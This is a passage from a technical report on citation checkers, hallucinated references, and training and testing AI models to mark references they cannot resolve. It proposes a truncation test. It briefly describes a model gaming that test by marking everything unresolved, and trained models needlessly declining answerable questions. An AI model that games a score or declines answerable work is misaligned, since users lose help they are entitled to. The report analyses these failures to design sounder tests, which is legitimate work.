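If the answers vary instead, the assistant can tell that it is uncertain but not why. A model may alternate between *Roe* and *Dionisio* because both fit the fragment, or because it can't remember which one begins on page 1. The margin between answering and abstaining has the same limitation, because Nguyen and colleagues count both "don't know" and "ambiguous" as ways to begin an abstention.

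The assistant needs to separate the two doubts because a lookup can remove only the first. Even an assistant that is certain of every detail of all four cases still has reason to ask the paralegal what the brief is about.

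## Citation checkers and the verdict that a reference is unresolved

Citation checkers are programs that look up every reference in a document and report the ones that seem wrong. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes how ICLR, a machine learning conference, ran one on its submissions and rejected all papers with references confirmed to be invented. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper because the checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references whose titles the authors had translated into English. ACL, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 papers it had already accepted, according to its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*.

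An assistant can use the same methods to check its own completions or a user's reference list. The difficult part is deciding what to conclude when a search finds nothing.

### From a reference to a verdict

Most checkers split a reference into fields, query several databases, compare the fields with what they find, and decide. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CITEANCHOR*, describe a system from October that does this in five steps:

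1. A language model extracts the title, authors, venue, year and identifier. Rules then determine whether the reference is to a paper, a book or a web resource, and a model decides if the rules can't.
2. The program searches for the work. For a paper, it follows any DOI or arXiv number and queries databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex. It turns to Google only if these produce no plausible record, which happened for 13% of the references in the main test.
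3. It compares each field with the records and labels it a match, missing or a conflict.
4. Fixed rules turn the labels into a verdict of real or fake. If the rules can't settle the matter, a language model judges it three times and the majority wins.
5. If the verdict is fake, the program looks for the work that the writer meant. It proposes a correction only if the evidence supports exactly one candidate.

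The labels work like this:

| Field | Match | Missing | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Same words, or a clear short form | Some overlap, but too little to decide | Clearly different |
| Authors | Names largely agree | Evidence is partial or inconclusive | A reliable list contradicts the names |
| Year | Fits a version of the work | No year available | Fits no version |
| Identifier | Leads to the same work | Absent or incomplete | Leads to a different work |

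"Missing" means that the evidence can't settle the question, even if the field has something in it. This suits partial references, because a DOI that has lost its last digits counts as missing and doesn't make the reference look false. Databases often leave out some authors, so the program treats an extra name as a conflict only when two independent records lack it.

One reference in the test cites a real paper, "Atom3d: Tasks on molecules in three dimensions", but seven of the ten authors it lists aren't among the paper's 13. CiteAnchor found that the title matched but the authors conflicted, so it labeled the reference fake but still identified the paper. Another reference, to "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", has an arXiv number that belongs to a different paper. Some web pages repeat the reference, but no bibliographic record has that title. CiteAnchor labeled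 it fake too and proposed no correction.

### How accurate CiteAnchor is

The test references came from *CiteAudit*, which collected 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts. Its "fake" label covers both nonexistent works and real works cited with serious errors. With GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, CiteAnchor gave the right verdict on 95.7% of references. That sounds better than it is, because a program that called every reference correct would score 86.1%. The two kinds of mistake are more informative:

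| Checker | Faulty references found | Correct references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial service | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own checker, Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own checker, GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.3% | 4.2% |
| CiteAnchor, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 1.9% |

CiteAnchor beats *CiteAudit*'s checker when both use Luna. But *CiteAudit*'s original checker, which uses Gemini 3 Flash, finds more of the faulty references than CiteAnchor and has almost the same F1 score (0.838 against 0.841). CiteAnchor's clearest advantage is its low rate of false alarms.

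Results on artificial errors can be a poor guide to these rates. *CiteAudit* also includes a test set with 3,586 clean, correct references. GPT-5.2 flagged none of these, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 correct references from real manuscripts. The paper's claim that results on the two sets are strongly consistent is therefore hard to accept.

CiteAnchor also has only two final verdicts, real and fake, and it returns "fake" if none of its searches find the work. A "fake" verdict can rest on two very different grounds. Of the 432 references CiteAnchor flagged with Luna, a record contradicted 212, and CiteAnchor found no work supporting the other 220.

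The search for a correction is more cautious. Tong and colleagues had annotators trace 423 of the faulty references, and 252 pointed to one identifiable work. CiteAnchor proposed a source for 166 of these and was right about 158. The same model with ordinary web search proposed 215 and was right about 194. If a right proposal gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, CiteAnchor scores 158 − 9 × 8 = 86 and web search scores 194 − 9 × 21 = 5. The annotators could not establish a source for the other 171 references. CiteAnchor correctly flagged 158 of them without naming a source, and web search did so for 53.

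### Why "not found" does not mean "fabricated"

A search can miss a real work because the database doesn't contain it. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a checker that queries three databases for this reason. Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older works. Semantic Scholar is strong in computer science and biomedicine. OpenAlex has the broadest coverage, but its records vary in quality.

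The database may also fail to respond. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) report in *HALLMARK*, a comparison of citation checkers first released in July, that Semantic Scholar rejected their access key throughout one of their tests. A checker that treats this kind of rejection as "no record found" will flag good references.

Models that check references from memory do worse on new papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the correct references in *HALLMARK*'s main test, which were mostly to papers from 2021 to 2023. For papers from 2024 and 2025, it wrongly flagged 76% of the correct references. Search may not help much, because new papers take time to be indexed.

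Parsing errors can do the most damage. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models did not resolve, and took this as evidence that invented citations were widespread. He withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). His program had extracted the citations from PDF files, where spaces often disappear. If a DOI ran into the words after it, the program looked up the whole string, found nothing and marked the DOI as hallucinated.

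He repeated the audit using the papers' source files. Of the 939 citations he had called phantoms, 652 led to the cited work and none was fabricated. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. Among the 9,012 scholarly references that he could check, he found 13 fabrications, or 0.14%, and 11 of them were in two papers. The first audit had missed all 13. An AI assistant helped prepare the verdicts, and no second person checked them independently. Even if the few cases he couldn't settle were all fabricated, the rate would be 0.19%.

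Similar titles cause the opposite mistake, making fabricated references look real. Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real publications. One credits Lin, Chen and Liu with a paper called "ContrastiveMix" about understanding spoken language, but the real ContrastiveMix paper is about information retrieval and has different authors. Two others carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number would seem to confirm them. The new audit's first automated pass flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five of them were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones.

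Web links raise the same problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. They class links without one as hallucinated, although a real page that nobody archived would look the same. Their tool puts blocked pages, time-outs and other unclear responses in a separate "unknown" category. When they opened 600 links from that category in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

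### What an unresolved category contains

Some checkers have a third verdict for references they can neither confirm nor reject. Zhao and colleagues used one in their test of four older models working from memory. Besides the plain, date-limited and survey requests already described, they tried a ban on claiming access to memorised training documents, and then all three restrictions together. A program then searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar and scored each candidate:

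score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The program labelled a reference "existing" if its best candidate scored at least 0.85, "unresolved" if it scored from 0.60 up to 0.85, and "fabricated" if it scored below 0.60 or the program found no candidate. The last rule again treats a failed search as proof that the reference was invented.

A single score also hides which fields disagree. Suppose a user correctly cites a preprint, but the database has only the journal version from two years later. The title and authors match, the year and venue don't, and the score is 0.80. A real title with invented authors and the right year and venue also scores 0.80. Both references are "unresolved", although the first is fine and the second is seriously wrong, and CiteAnchor's labels would distinguish them.

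Between 36% and 61% of the references were unresolved, depending on the model and instructions. The researchers checked 100 references by hand, including 35 of the unresolved ones. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, four existed, and 15 remained unresolved after the manual search. Because the sample was small, the true share of fabrications among unresolved references could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 62%.

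This seems to contradict İlter, whose missing references were nearly all real, because the two sets of references came from different sources. İlter's came from papers that researchers had written and posted, where fabrication is rare, while these came from models working from memory, which often fabricate references. An assistant should therefore treat an unresolved reference with much more suspicion if a model wrote it than if the user copied it from a published bibliography.

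### What *HALLMARK* found about missing evidence

*HALLMARK* contains 2,526 references in BibTeX format with 14 kinds of error, from invented DOIs to titles wrong by a word or two. Kim and colleagues tested a simple DOI lookup, twelve language models working from memory, and several systems that could search. They also tested their own program, bibtex-updater, but left it out of the ranking because they developed it alongside the benchmark.

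Access to databases made one problem worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of correct references from memory and 43% when it could run bibtex-updater as a tool. The researchers found that models with search tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned no match. To test this explanation, they took the search results from three databases and applied different rules to them:

| Rule | Faulty references found | Correct references flagged |
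|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if most have no match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if none has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging a reference only when none of the three databases returned a match removed most of the false alarms but missed most of the errors. The rules checked only titles, so they accepted a real title with the wrong authors or venue. A checker can catch many of these errors by also looking for contradictions, as bibtex-updater does. It found 82.0% of the faulty references and flagged 5.1% of the correct ones.

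In those figures, a reference counts as correct whenever bibtex-updater couldn't reach a verdict, which happened for 14% of the test. If undecided references count as faulty instead, the tool finds 98.7% of the errors but flags 14.0% of the correct references. A published false-alarm rate means little unless the developer also explains how undecided cases were counted.

### False alarms when fabrications are rare

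A little over half of the references in *HALLMARK*'s main test are faulty, far more than in ordinary bibliographies. Suppose that a bibliography has 1,000 references and 1% of them are fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 found 90.6% of the faulty references in the test and flagged 15.4% of the correct ones. At those rates it would flag

0.906 × 10 = 9 of the 10 fabricated references

0.154 × 990 = 152 of the 990 correct references

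so only about one flag in 18 would be right. The other checkers would do this:

| Checker | Fabricated references flagged, of 10 | Correct references flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 2 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 152 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 407 |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | 10 | 473 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 695 |
| bibtex-updater | 8 | 50 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for undecided cases | 10 | 37 |

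At the rates from its own, different test, CiteAnchor would flag eight fabricated references and about 19 correct ones, which is still more than two false alarms for each fabricated one it catches.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a person should review every flag, and that the right checker depends on the job. A conference with few fabrications and little reviewing time should choose one with a low false-alarm rate. An author checking a paper before submission, or anyone for whom a missed fabrication would have serious consequences, can accept more false alarms to catch more errors. For papers that appeared more than a year after a model's training ended, the researchers found no checker reliable unless the prompt reminded the model of its cutoff date. Even then, most models improved mainly by giving no verdict.

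By this reasoning, an assistant should use a sensitive checker on references a model has just written from memory, because many of them may be wrong. It should be slower to warn about references in a published paper's bibliography. In both cases, it should not delete or replace a reference just because the checker flagged it.

The checkers' ranking also depends on what counts as an error. If a real paper with the wrong venue doesn't count as hallucinated, flagging it is a false alarm, and bibtex-updater alone ranks above bibtex-updater combined with Sonnet.

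### An audit of 111 million references

If most of a checker's flags are false alarms, the number of flags can't show how common fabrication is. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by measuring how the number of unmatched references changed over time. (They are a different group from the one that tested the four models.) They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical articles.

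Their program searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of the rest.

The researchers counted only the increase in the share of unmatched references since late 2022 as hallucination. The share had been fairly stable until then, before many people used language models, so they took that level as the normal rate of typing mistakes, parsing errors and gaps in the databases. If 1.0% of references had gone unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, for example, the estimate would be 0.4%.

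By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in the whole of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, although the researchers sampled only a tenth of its recent papers.

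The method can't identify which references are invented, and it works only if ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. If researchers began citing more obscure or very recent work, some of the increase would not come from invented references. But the increase was larger in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which suggests that language models caused much of the increase. The total may even be too low, since the audit looked only for nonexistent titles and would miss a real title with invented authors.

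The estimates for three of the four collections are well below the 1% in the worked example, so false alarms would outnumber real finds by even more. At PubMed Central's rate of 0.27%, Claude Opus 4.7 would raise more than 60 false alarms for every fabrication it found.

The audit also found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them and that the researchers couldn't link to any real publication. Their program accepted a title if several papers had cited it consistently, so an invented reference that enough authors copied would have passed. CiteAnchor avoids this by ignoring Google Scholar entries that come only from reference lists.

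### What an unresolved verdict should record

"Unresolved" is only useful if the next person can tell why. For the survey on efficient deployment that CiteAnchor couldn't trace, an assistant might write:

> This reference is unresolved as of 5 December 2026. Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv have no record with this title. Semantic Scholar did not respond. The arXiv number 2307.03744 exists but belongs to a different paper. No record confirms the title, author or year. Where did you find this reference?

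The note lists the databases the assistant searched and separately identifies the one that failed to respond. İlter's second audit likewise separated "not found", which required every search to finish, from "not checked". In this example, the user or the assistant can retry Semantic Scholar without repeating the other searches. The date matters because a paper missing today may be in the databases next month.

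The note also reports the identifier and title results separately, since the two disagree. If the assistant finds a record with the right title but different authors, it should name that record and list the cited authors who don't appear in it. The user can then see that the work exists and that only the author list needs attention. If the record merely lacks a field, the assistant should say that it couldn't confirm the field, without suggesting that it is wrong.

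Finally, the note shows what is still missing and includes a request for something the user may be able to supply. The request would be different if the search had found too many works. For "Chaki ieee25", the assistant should list the papers that fit, if there are only a few, and ask what the right one is about. Tong and colleagues return the same "None" whether they find no supported work or several, so a user who saw only that answer wouldn't know whether to look for another source or choose from a list.

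## Training and testing a model to mark what it cannot resolve

How readily an assistant writes a note like that depends on its training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers push models towards guessing, first with the text they train them on and then with the tests they use to compare them. The four researchers, three of them then at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

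### Why a base model makes errors

The first stage of training, called pretraining, fits a model to a huge body of text and produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues prove that some base-model errors are unavoidable even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof compares writing with checking. A base model gives each possible statement a probability, so a program could use it as a classifier by accepting the statements above some cut-off and rejecting the rest. If even a good classifier can't separate the true statements of some kind from the false ones, a base model can't write them reliably either:

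error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − small corrections

A classifier can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but the page number on which a court decision begins follows none. If a decision never came up in training, the classifier can only guess whether a page number is correct. Its error rate is then near 50%, so by the formula the model's own error rate is near 100%.

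To estimate how often this happens, the researchers count facts that occur exactly once. Suppose the training text states the first page number of a court case ten times: five times for *Roe v. Wade*, twice for *Miranda v. Arizona*, and once each for three obscure cases. The singleton rate is the share of these statements about a case that occurs only once, here 3 in 10. This is also roughly the chance that the next such statement would concern a case the text never mentioned, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may well remember the three obscure cases, but their number suggests how many others were missing from the text. If people ask about cases in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 30% of their questions will concern an unfamiliar case. The base model will still answer with a page number, because the training text had page numbers in such places.

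The full theorem, with *N* statements in the training text, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *W* is the number of possible wrong answers and *δ* measures miscalibration, which is normally small after pretraining. If a text contains 100 million statements of birthdays and 20% of them are singletons, the minimum error rate is

0.20 − 2/364 − 0.015 = 0.18

less *δ*. With only ten statements the third term is far greater than 1, so the example with the court cases illustrates the idea but the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The theorem is also weak for short gaps. If a DOI has lost one digit, there are nine wrong answers, and the second term alone (2/9, or 0.22) cancels a singleton rate of 20%.

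References fit this account less well than birthdays do. Kalai and colleagues point out that authors list their work on web pages and CVs, so few publications should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing publications. They suggest that a neural network stores such facts less reliably than a database. Another possibility is that many mentions of a paper leave out its volume and pages, which would make those details rarer in the training text than the title. That would fit Rao and Callison-Burch's results, in which models did worse on the pages of rarely cited papers than on the journals or years.

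A finished assistant doesn't have to guess, even if its base model does. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why tests keep models guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be helpful and accurate, and compare versions on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none, so a model gets the best score by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but perhaps less than it gives a fair answer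 that contains an invented detail.

One example is SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Wang and colleagues also used. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

The researchers propose to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. On average, answering then gains points only when the model's confidence is above *t*. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) This reverses the rule from the start of the report, which derived the threshold from the harm of an error.

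Penalizing errors is an old idea, used in some school exams. Kalai and colleagues extend it by proposing that the question state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors are serious. They also want the main benchmarks to do this, because a separate hallucination test has little effect when a dozen others reward guessing.

They tried the idea on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models that newer ones have since replaced. They also gave each model a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered twice, compared the two answers, and declined if they disagreed. The first four columns show results when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and the error rates follow from the published scores. The last two columns show the average score when the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1:

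| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check | Score, one answer | Score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. Every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check, but every model's score rose when the penalty was included.

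Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped without the check. GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt described the penalty, and would have scored 0.05 if the penalty had applied without its knowledge. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that even with better search, some questions will have no findable answer, and a test that does not penalize wrong answers will still reward guessing when the search fails. Searches often fail to resolve partial references, because even a perfect search for "410 U.S. 1" returns four cases.

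A second complaint is that real users almost never state a confidence threshold. The researchers concede this and say tests with unstated penalties are closer to ordinary use. This problem matters less for references, because the organization that deploys the assistant can state the threshold for all its users. A law firm could write in its standing instructions that "a wrong citation does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good."

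The claim that tests cause guessing is harder to assess. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing. The SimpleQA experiment supports only part of this. It shows that a developer who judges by accuracy would reject a useful safeguard, but the researchers didn't train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less.

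Kalai and colleagues' theory classifies an answer as right or wrong using only the question and the answer. They acknowledge this limitation, which is the theory's largest gap for partial references. If somebody asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model describes mobile phones, the theory cannot count that as an error. Every wrong match is an error of this kind, such as answering *Roe* when the paralegal's brief cited *Dionisio*. A test for partial references therefore needs a record of what the user meant.

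### Training on requests with values removed

The simplest way to get such a record is to start with a complete request and delete something. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ASKTOACT*, used this method to teach a model to ask about missing values in tool calls:

1. They took requests from existing datasets that already came with the correct tool calls.
2. They chose one or more arguments to remove, sometimes from several calls at once, and left some requests complete.
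3. GPT-4 rewrote the request, either dropping the value or replacing it with something vaguer. A request that named fried chicken and the ride service Lyft might lose both.
4. A program discarded rewrites in which the new wording was too close to the original value. This left 3,684 requests.
5. GPT-4 wrote the questions an assistant should ask, and templates supplied the user's answers from the removed values.

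They also inserted mistakes into 1,565 of the conversations, such as a question about something the user had already said, and followed each one with a correction. During training, they excluded the mistakes from the calculation that adjusts the model, so that it learned to make the corrections without learning the mistakes.

They then trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, and tested it with simulated users of varying helpfulness. Some of the tests used kinds of tools that were absent from the training data:

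| Measure | Familiar tools, before | Familiar tools, after | New tools, before | New tools, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values recovered | 69.1% | 79.5% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Success rate of questions | 18.4% | 68.5% | 13.8% | 41.8% |
| Accuracy of final arguments (F1) | 1.8% | 73.4% | 3.2% | 52.6% |

The untrained model recovered many of the values by asking about nearly everything, but it then rarely produced a usable call. In a smaller test with 100 requests, the share of turns in which the model asked for something the user had clearly stated fell from 25.4% to 9.0% after training. Training on the ordinary conversations alone lowered it to 11.5%. The inserted mistakes mainly helped the model ask about more of the missing values. It failed to ask about 26.8% of them, compared with 34.3% without the inserted mistakes, but the share of vague questions doubled, from 7.4% to 15.3%.

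Only 296 of the 3,684 requests were complete, so an assistant that always assumed something was missing would be right 92% of the time. Training on that mix does little to teach a model when not to mark anything as missing.

Other researchers have mixed missing values into broader training data, with uneven results. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, raised a Llama model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard's missing-value tasks from 7.0% to 30.5%, but the score of IBM's smaller Granite model fell from 19.0% to 16.5%. (As explained earlier, an agent can pass those tasks without asking anything.)

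The removal method suits references well, because any complete citation can supply both the fragment and the answer. But AskToAct treats every removed value as something to ask the user about, and its simulated users usually know the answer. With references, arithmetic or a look-up can fill some gaps, and some users, like the paralegal, don't have the answer. The right response therefore depends on how many real items still fit the fragment, as well as on what was deleted.

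### Rewarding a model for stopping when it notices a gap

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues reported that such models often notice that information is missing and then answer anyway. An underspecified task lacks something needed to solve it, such as a school maths problem with one number removed. The models they studied needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to notice the gap, but they kept going and sometimes filled it with an estimate. For instance, a model asked about students on a campus might pick a number it considers common and calculate with that. An assistant that guesses a missing page number is doing much the same thing.

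The researchers trained four small reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. They came from two collections: maths problems with a value removed, and a mixture of 20 datasets that also includes false premises and questions nobody can answer. For each attempt, the model received a reward of

0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

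Accuracy is 1 for a right answer to an answerable question or for declining an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to mention that something is missing. If the model notices in the fifth sentence of 20 and eventually declines, it gets

0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.625

whereas stopping at the fifth sentence would have earned the full 1. If it notices and guesses anyway after 20 sentences, it gets 0.125. The last term is zero if the model never mentions a gap, so a guess then earns 0.5. That is an odd feature, because it treats an oblivious guess better than a knowing one, but neither can earn as much as declining.

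With this reward, the models declined unanswerable questions 14.7 percentage points more often on average, according to the paper's abstract. Their reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

The efficiency reward clearly made the models faster, but the paper's own comparisons make it doubtful that the shorter reasoning caused the better abstention. The researchers also trained the models with a reward for accuracy alone, which barely shortened the reasoning on unanswerable questions. On the 20-dataset mixture, excluding subjective questions and false premises, the share of unanswerable questions that the 4-billion-parameter models declined rose from 69% to 85% with the accuracy reward, but only to 77% with the efficiency reward. On the maths problems with a missing value, the average across all four models was 71% with the accuracy reward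 and 69% with the efficiency reward.

The accuracy reward worked without a penalty for errors because declining could be the right answer. This seems to conflict with Kalai and colleagues, but a plain right-or-wrong score stops rewarding guesses on questions where declining is the correct response. A test can therefore be repaired either by subtracting points for errors or by including items that nobody could complete and giving credit for marking them. The second method teaches a model to recognize that a fragment fits four cases. It doesn't teach caution about a page number that exists but that the model has forgotten, because a wrong guess and an abstention both have an accuracy of 0 on an answerable question.

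Better abstention also has drawbacks. In a separate test of one of the models, the version trained for efficiency declined 83.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 79.4%, but also declined 18.4% of the answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues compare that with 33.3% for a method that monitors the model's internal activity and interrupts its reasoning. They give no such rate for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether training raised or lowered needless abstention. Worryingly, three of the models solved between 92% and 95% of the complete maths problems at an early stage of training with the efficiency reward, but only 72% to 76% at the end. That is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 3 points, unless the untrained models were much worse than those early versions.

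All of the models are small, and every prompt included a warning that information might be missing. A user who pastes in a broken citation gives no such warning.

### A proposed truncation test

These pieces suggest a test specifically for partial references. The test below is a proposal, and its scores are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

The test starts with complete identifiers from a database and cuts characters off the end, keeping the original as the answer. A program then counts how many real items begin with what is left. For *Roe v. Wade*, using the same rules as before about what counts as a decision, the results are:

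| What the model sees | Characters removed | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 410 U.S. 113 | 0 | 1 |
| 410 U.S. 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 410 U.S. 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 410 U.S. | 3 | every decision in the volume |

The program has to count the matching cases because the number of missing characters is a poor guide to difficulty. An assistant is right to mark the gap when two digits are missing, but when only one is missing, a look-up still leads to a single case and marking the gap would waste the user's time.

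Some items should match nothing. "410 U.S. 12" is an example, since no decision in the volume begins on page 12 or on any page from 120 to 129. A finished volume of court reports is a good source for these items because no more decisions will be added to it. DOIs would need to be checked in more than one database.

The full reference behind each partial one should be chosen at random from the candidates. If the test used "410 U.S. 1" only with *Roe* as the answer, a model that always picked the famous case would look reliable. With random choice, that model would be right only a quarter of the time. This makes the test harsher than ordinary use, where people do ask about *Roe* more often than *Mara*, but it prevents a model from scoring well just by guessing the most famous case.

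Each response then counts as a correct completion, a wrong match, a fabrication, a useful mark or a needless mark. A mark leaves the gap open. It is useful if several items fit or none does and it gives the reason, and needless if only one item fits.

The prompt states that the end of the identifier may be missing and how answers are scored: 1 for a correct completion, −3 for a wrong match or a fabrication, and 0 for marking the reference as unresolved. With this scoring, an assistant should complete a reference only if it is more than 75% sure.

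Suppose that 60 of 100 items fit one record, 25 fit several and 15 fit none. All the assistants below can look things up:

| Assistant | Right completions | Wrong matches | Fabrications | Useful marks | Needless marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes everything | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Marks when unsure | 50 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 10 | 44 |
| Marks everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
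| Ideal | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The first assistant gets 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. The second completes only 52, gets 50 of them right, and scores 50 − 3 × 2 = 44. By plain accuracy, the first assistant ranks higher, with 60% to the second's 50%. It also matches the ideal assistant's 60%, because its lucky guesses on ambiguous items made up for the resolvable items it got wrong.

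Setting the penalty at 3 hardly affects the order of the first two. If each error subtracts *L* points, the first scores 60 − 40*L* and the second scores 50 − 2*L*, so the second is ahead whenever *L* is more than about 0.26. The second is therefore preferable even if a wrong reference does only a third as much harm as a right one does good.

A hundred items would be too few for a reliable comparison. Two errors in 52 completions are compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to about 13%, and at 13% the second assistant's expected score would drop to about 25. Several hundred items for each kind of identifier would be more informative.

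The researchers should run every test twice, with and without look-up. With look-up, the test measures whether the assistant searches, counts the results and acts on the count. Without it, the test measures memory and caution, and a mark that would be needless with look-up may be justified. A model that can't recall which case "410 U.S. 11" leads to is right to leave it open. To find out what the model can recall, the researchers could repeat the items with a penalty of 0 and an instruction to guess. If the model gets an item right several times in a row when it has to guess, but marks it when the penalty is 3, it is probably being too cautious. Repeating the test with penalties of 1 and 9 would also show whether the model marks more items as the penalty rises, the behaviour Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward.

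### How a model could game the test

In the table, an assistant that marks everything scores 60 points higher than one that completes everything. That ranking is defensible, since 40 wrong references can do more damage than 100 open ones, but nobody would want to use an assistant that marks everything. A developer who trained a model on this score might still produce one, especially if the model started out bad at the task, because leaving everything open is an easy way to raise the score from −60 to 0.

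An obvious fix is to charge for needless marks. At half a point each, the assistant that marks everything drops to −30 and the one that marks when unsure drops only to 39. But the charge also makes guessing more attractive. On an item with a single candidate, where the assistant has a chance *p* of being right, completing is now better than marking whenever

*p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) > −0.5

which means whenever *p* is above 62.5% instead of 75%. With look-up this does little harm, because an assistant that has found the only candidate should be nearly certain anyway. Without look-up, it would be better to leave the score alone and report the number of needless marks beside it.

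Giving credit for useful marks, as Tsvilodub and colleagues' training reward in effect does, creates the opposite risk. If each useful mark earned a full point, the assistant that marks everything would score 40 here. It would score 92 on a test with AskToAct's proportions, where 92% of requests had something missing. A model may also learn the proportions from experience, so developers should vary them between training and testing.

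Pairs of items offer better protection. One item gives "410 U.S. 1" alone, and the other adds that the brief concerns a grand jury's demand for voice recordings, which leaves only *Dionisio*. The assistant gets credit only if it marks the first as unresolved and completes the second, so an assistant that marks everything or completes everything fails every pair.

The test should also check the content of each mark. A model can easily add "[unverified]" after every reference, and a reader would soon ignore it. If a model marks "410 U.S. 1", the mark should count as useful only if the model explains that several decisions fit, and preferably names them. A program can compare the names with its own list of candidates without a human judge.

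### Whether a habit learned on DOIs would carry over to part numbers

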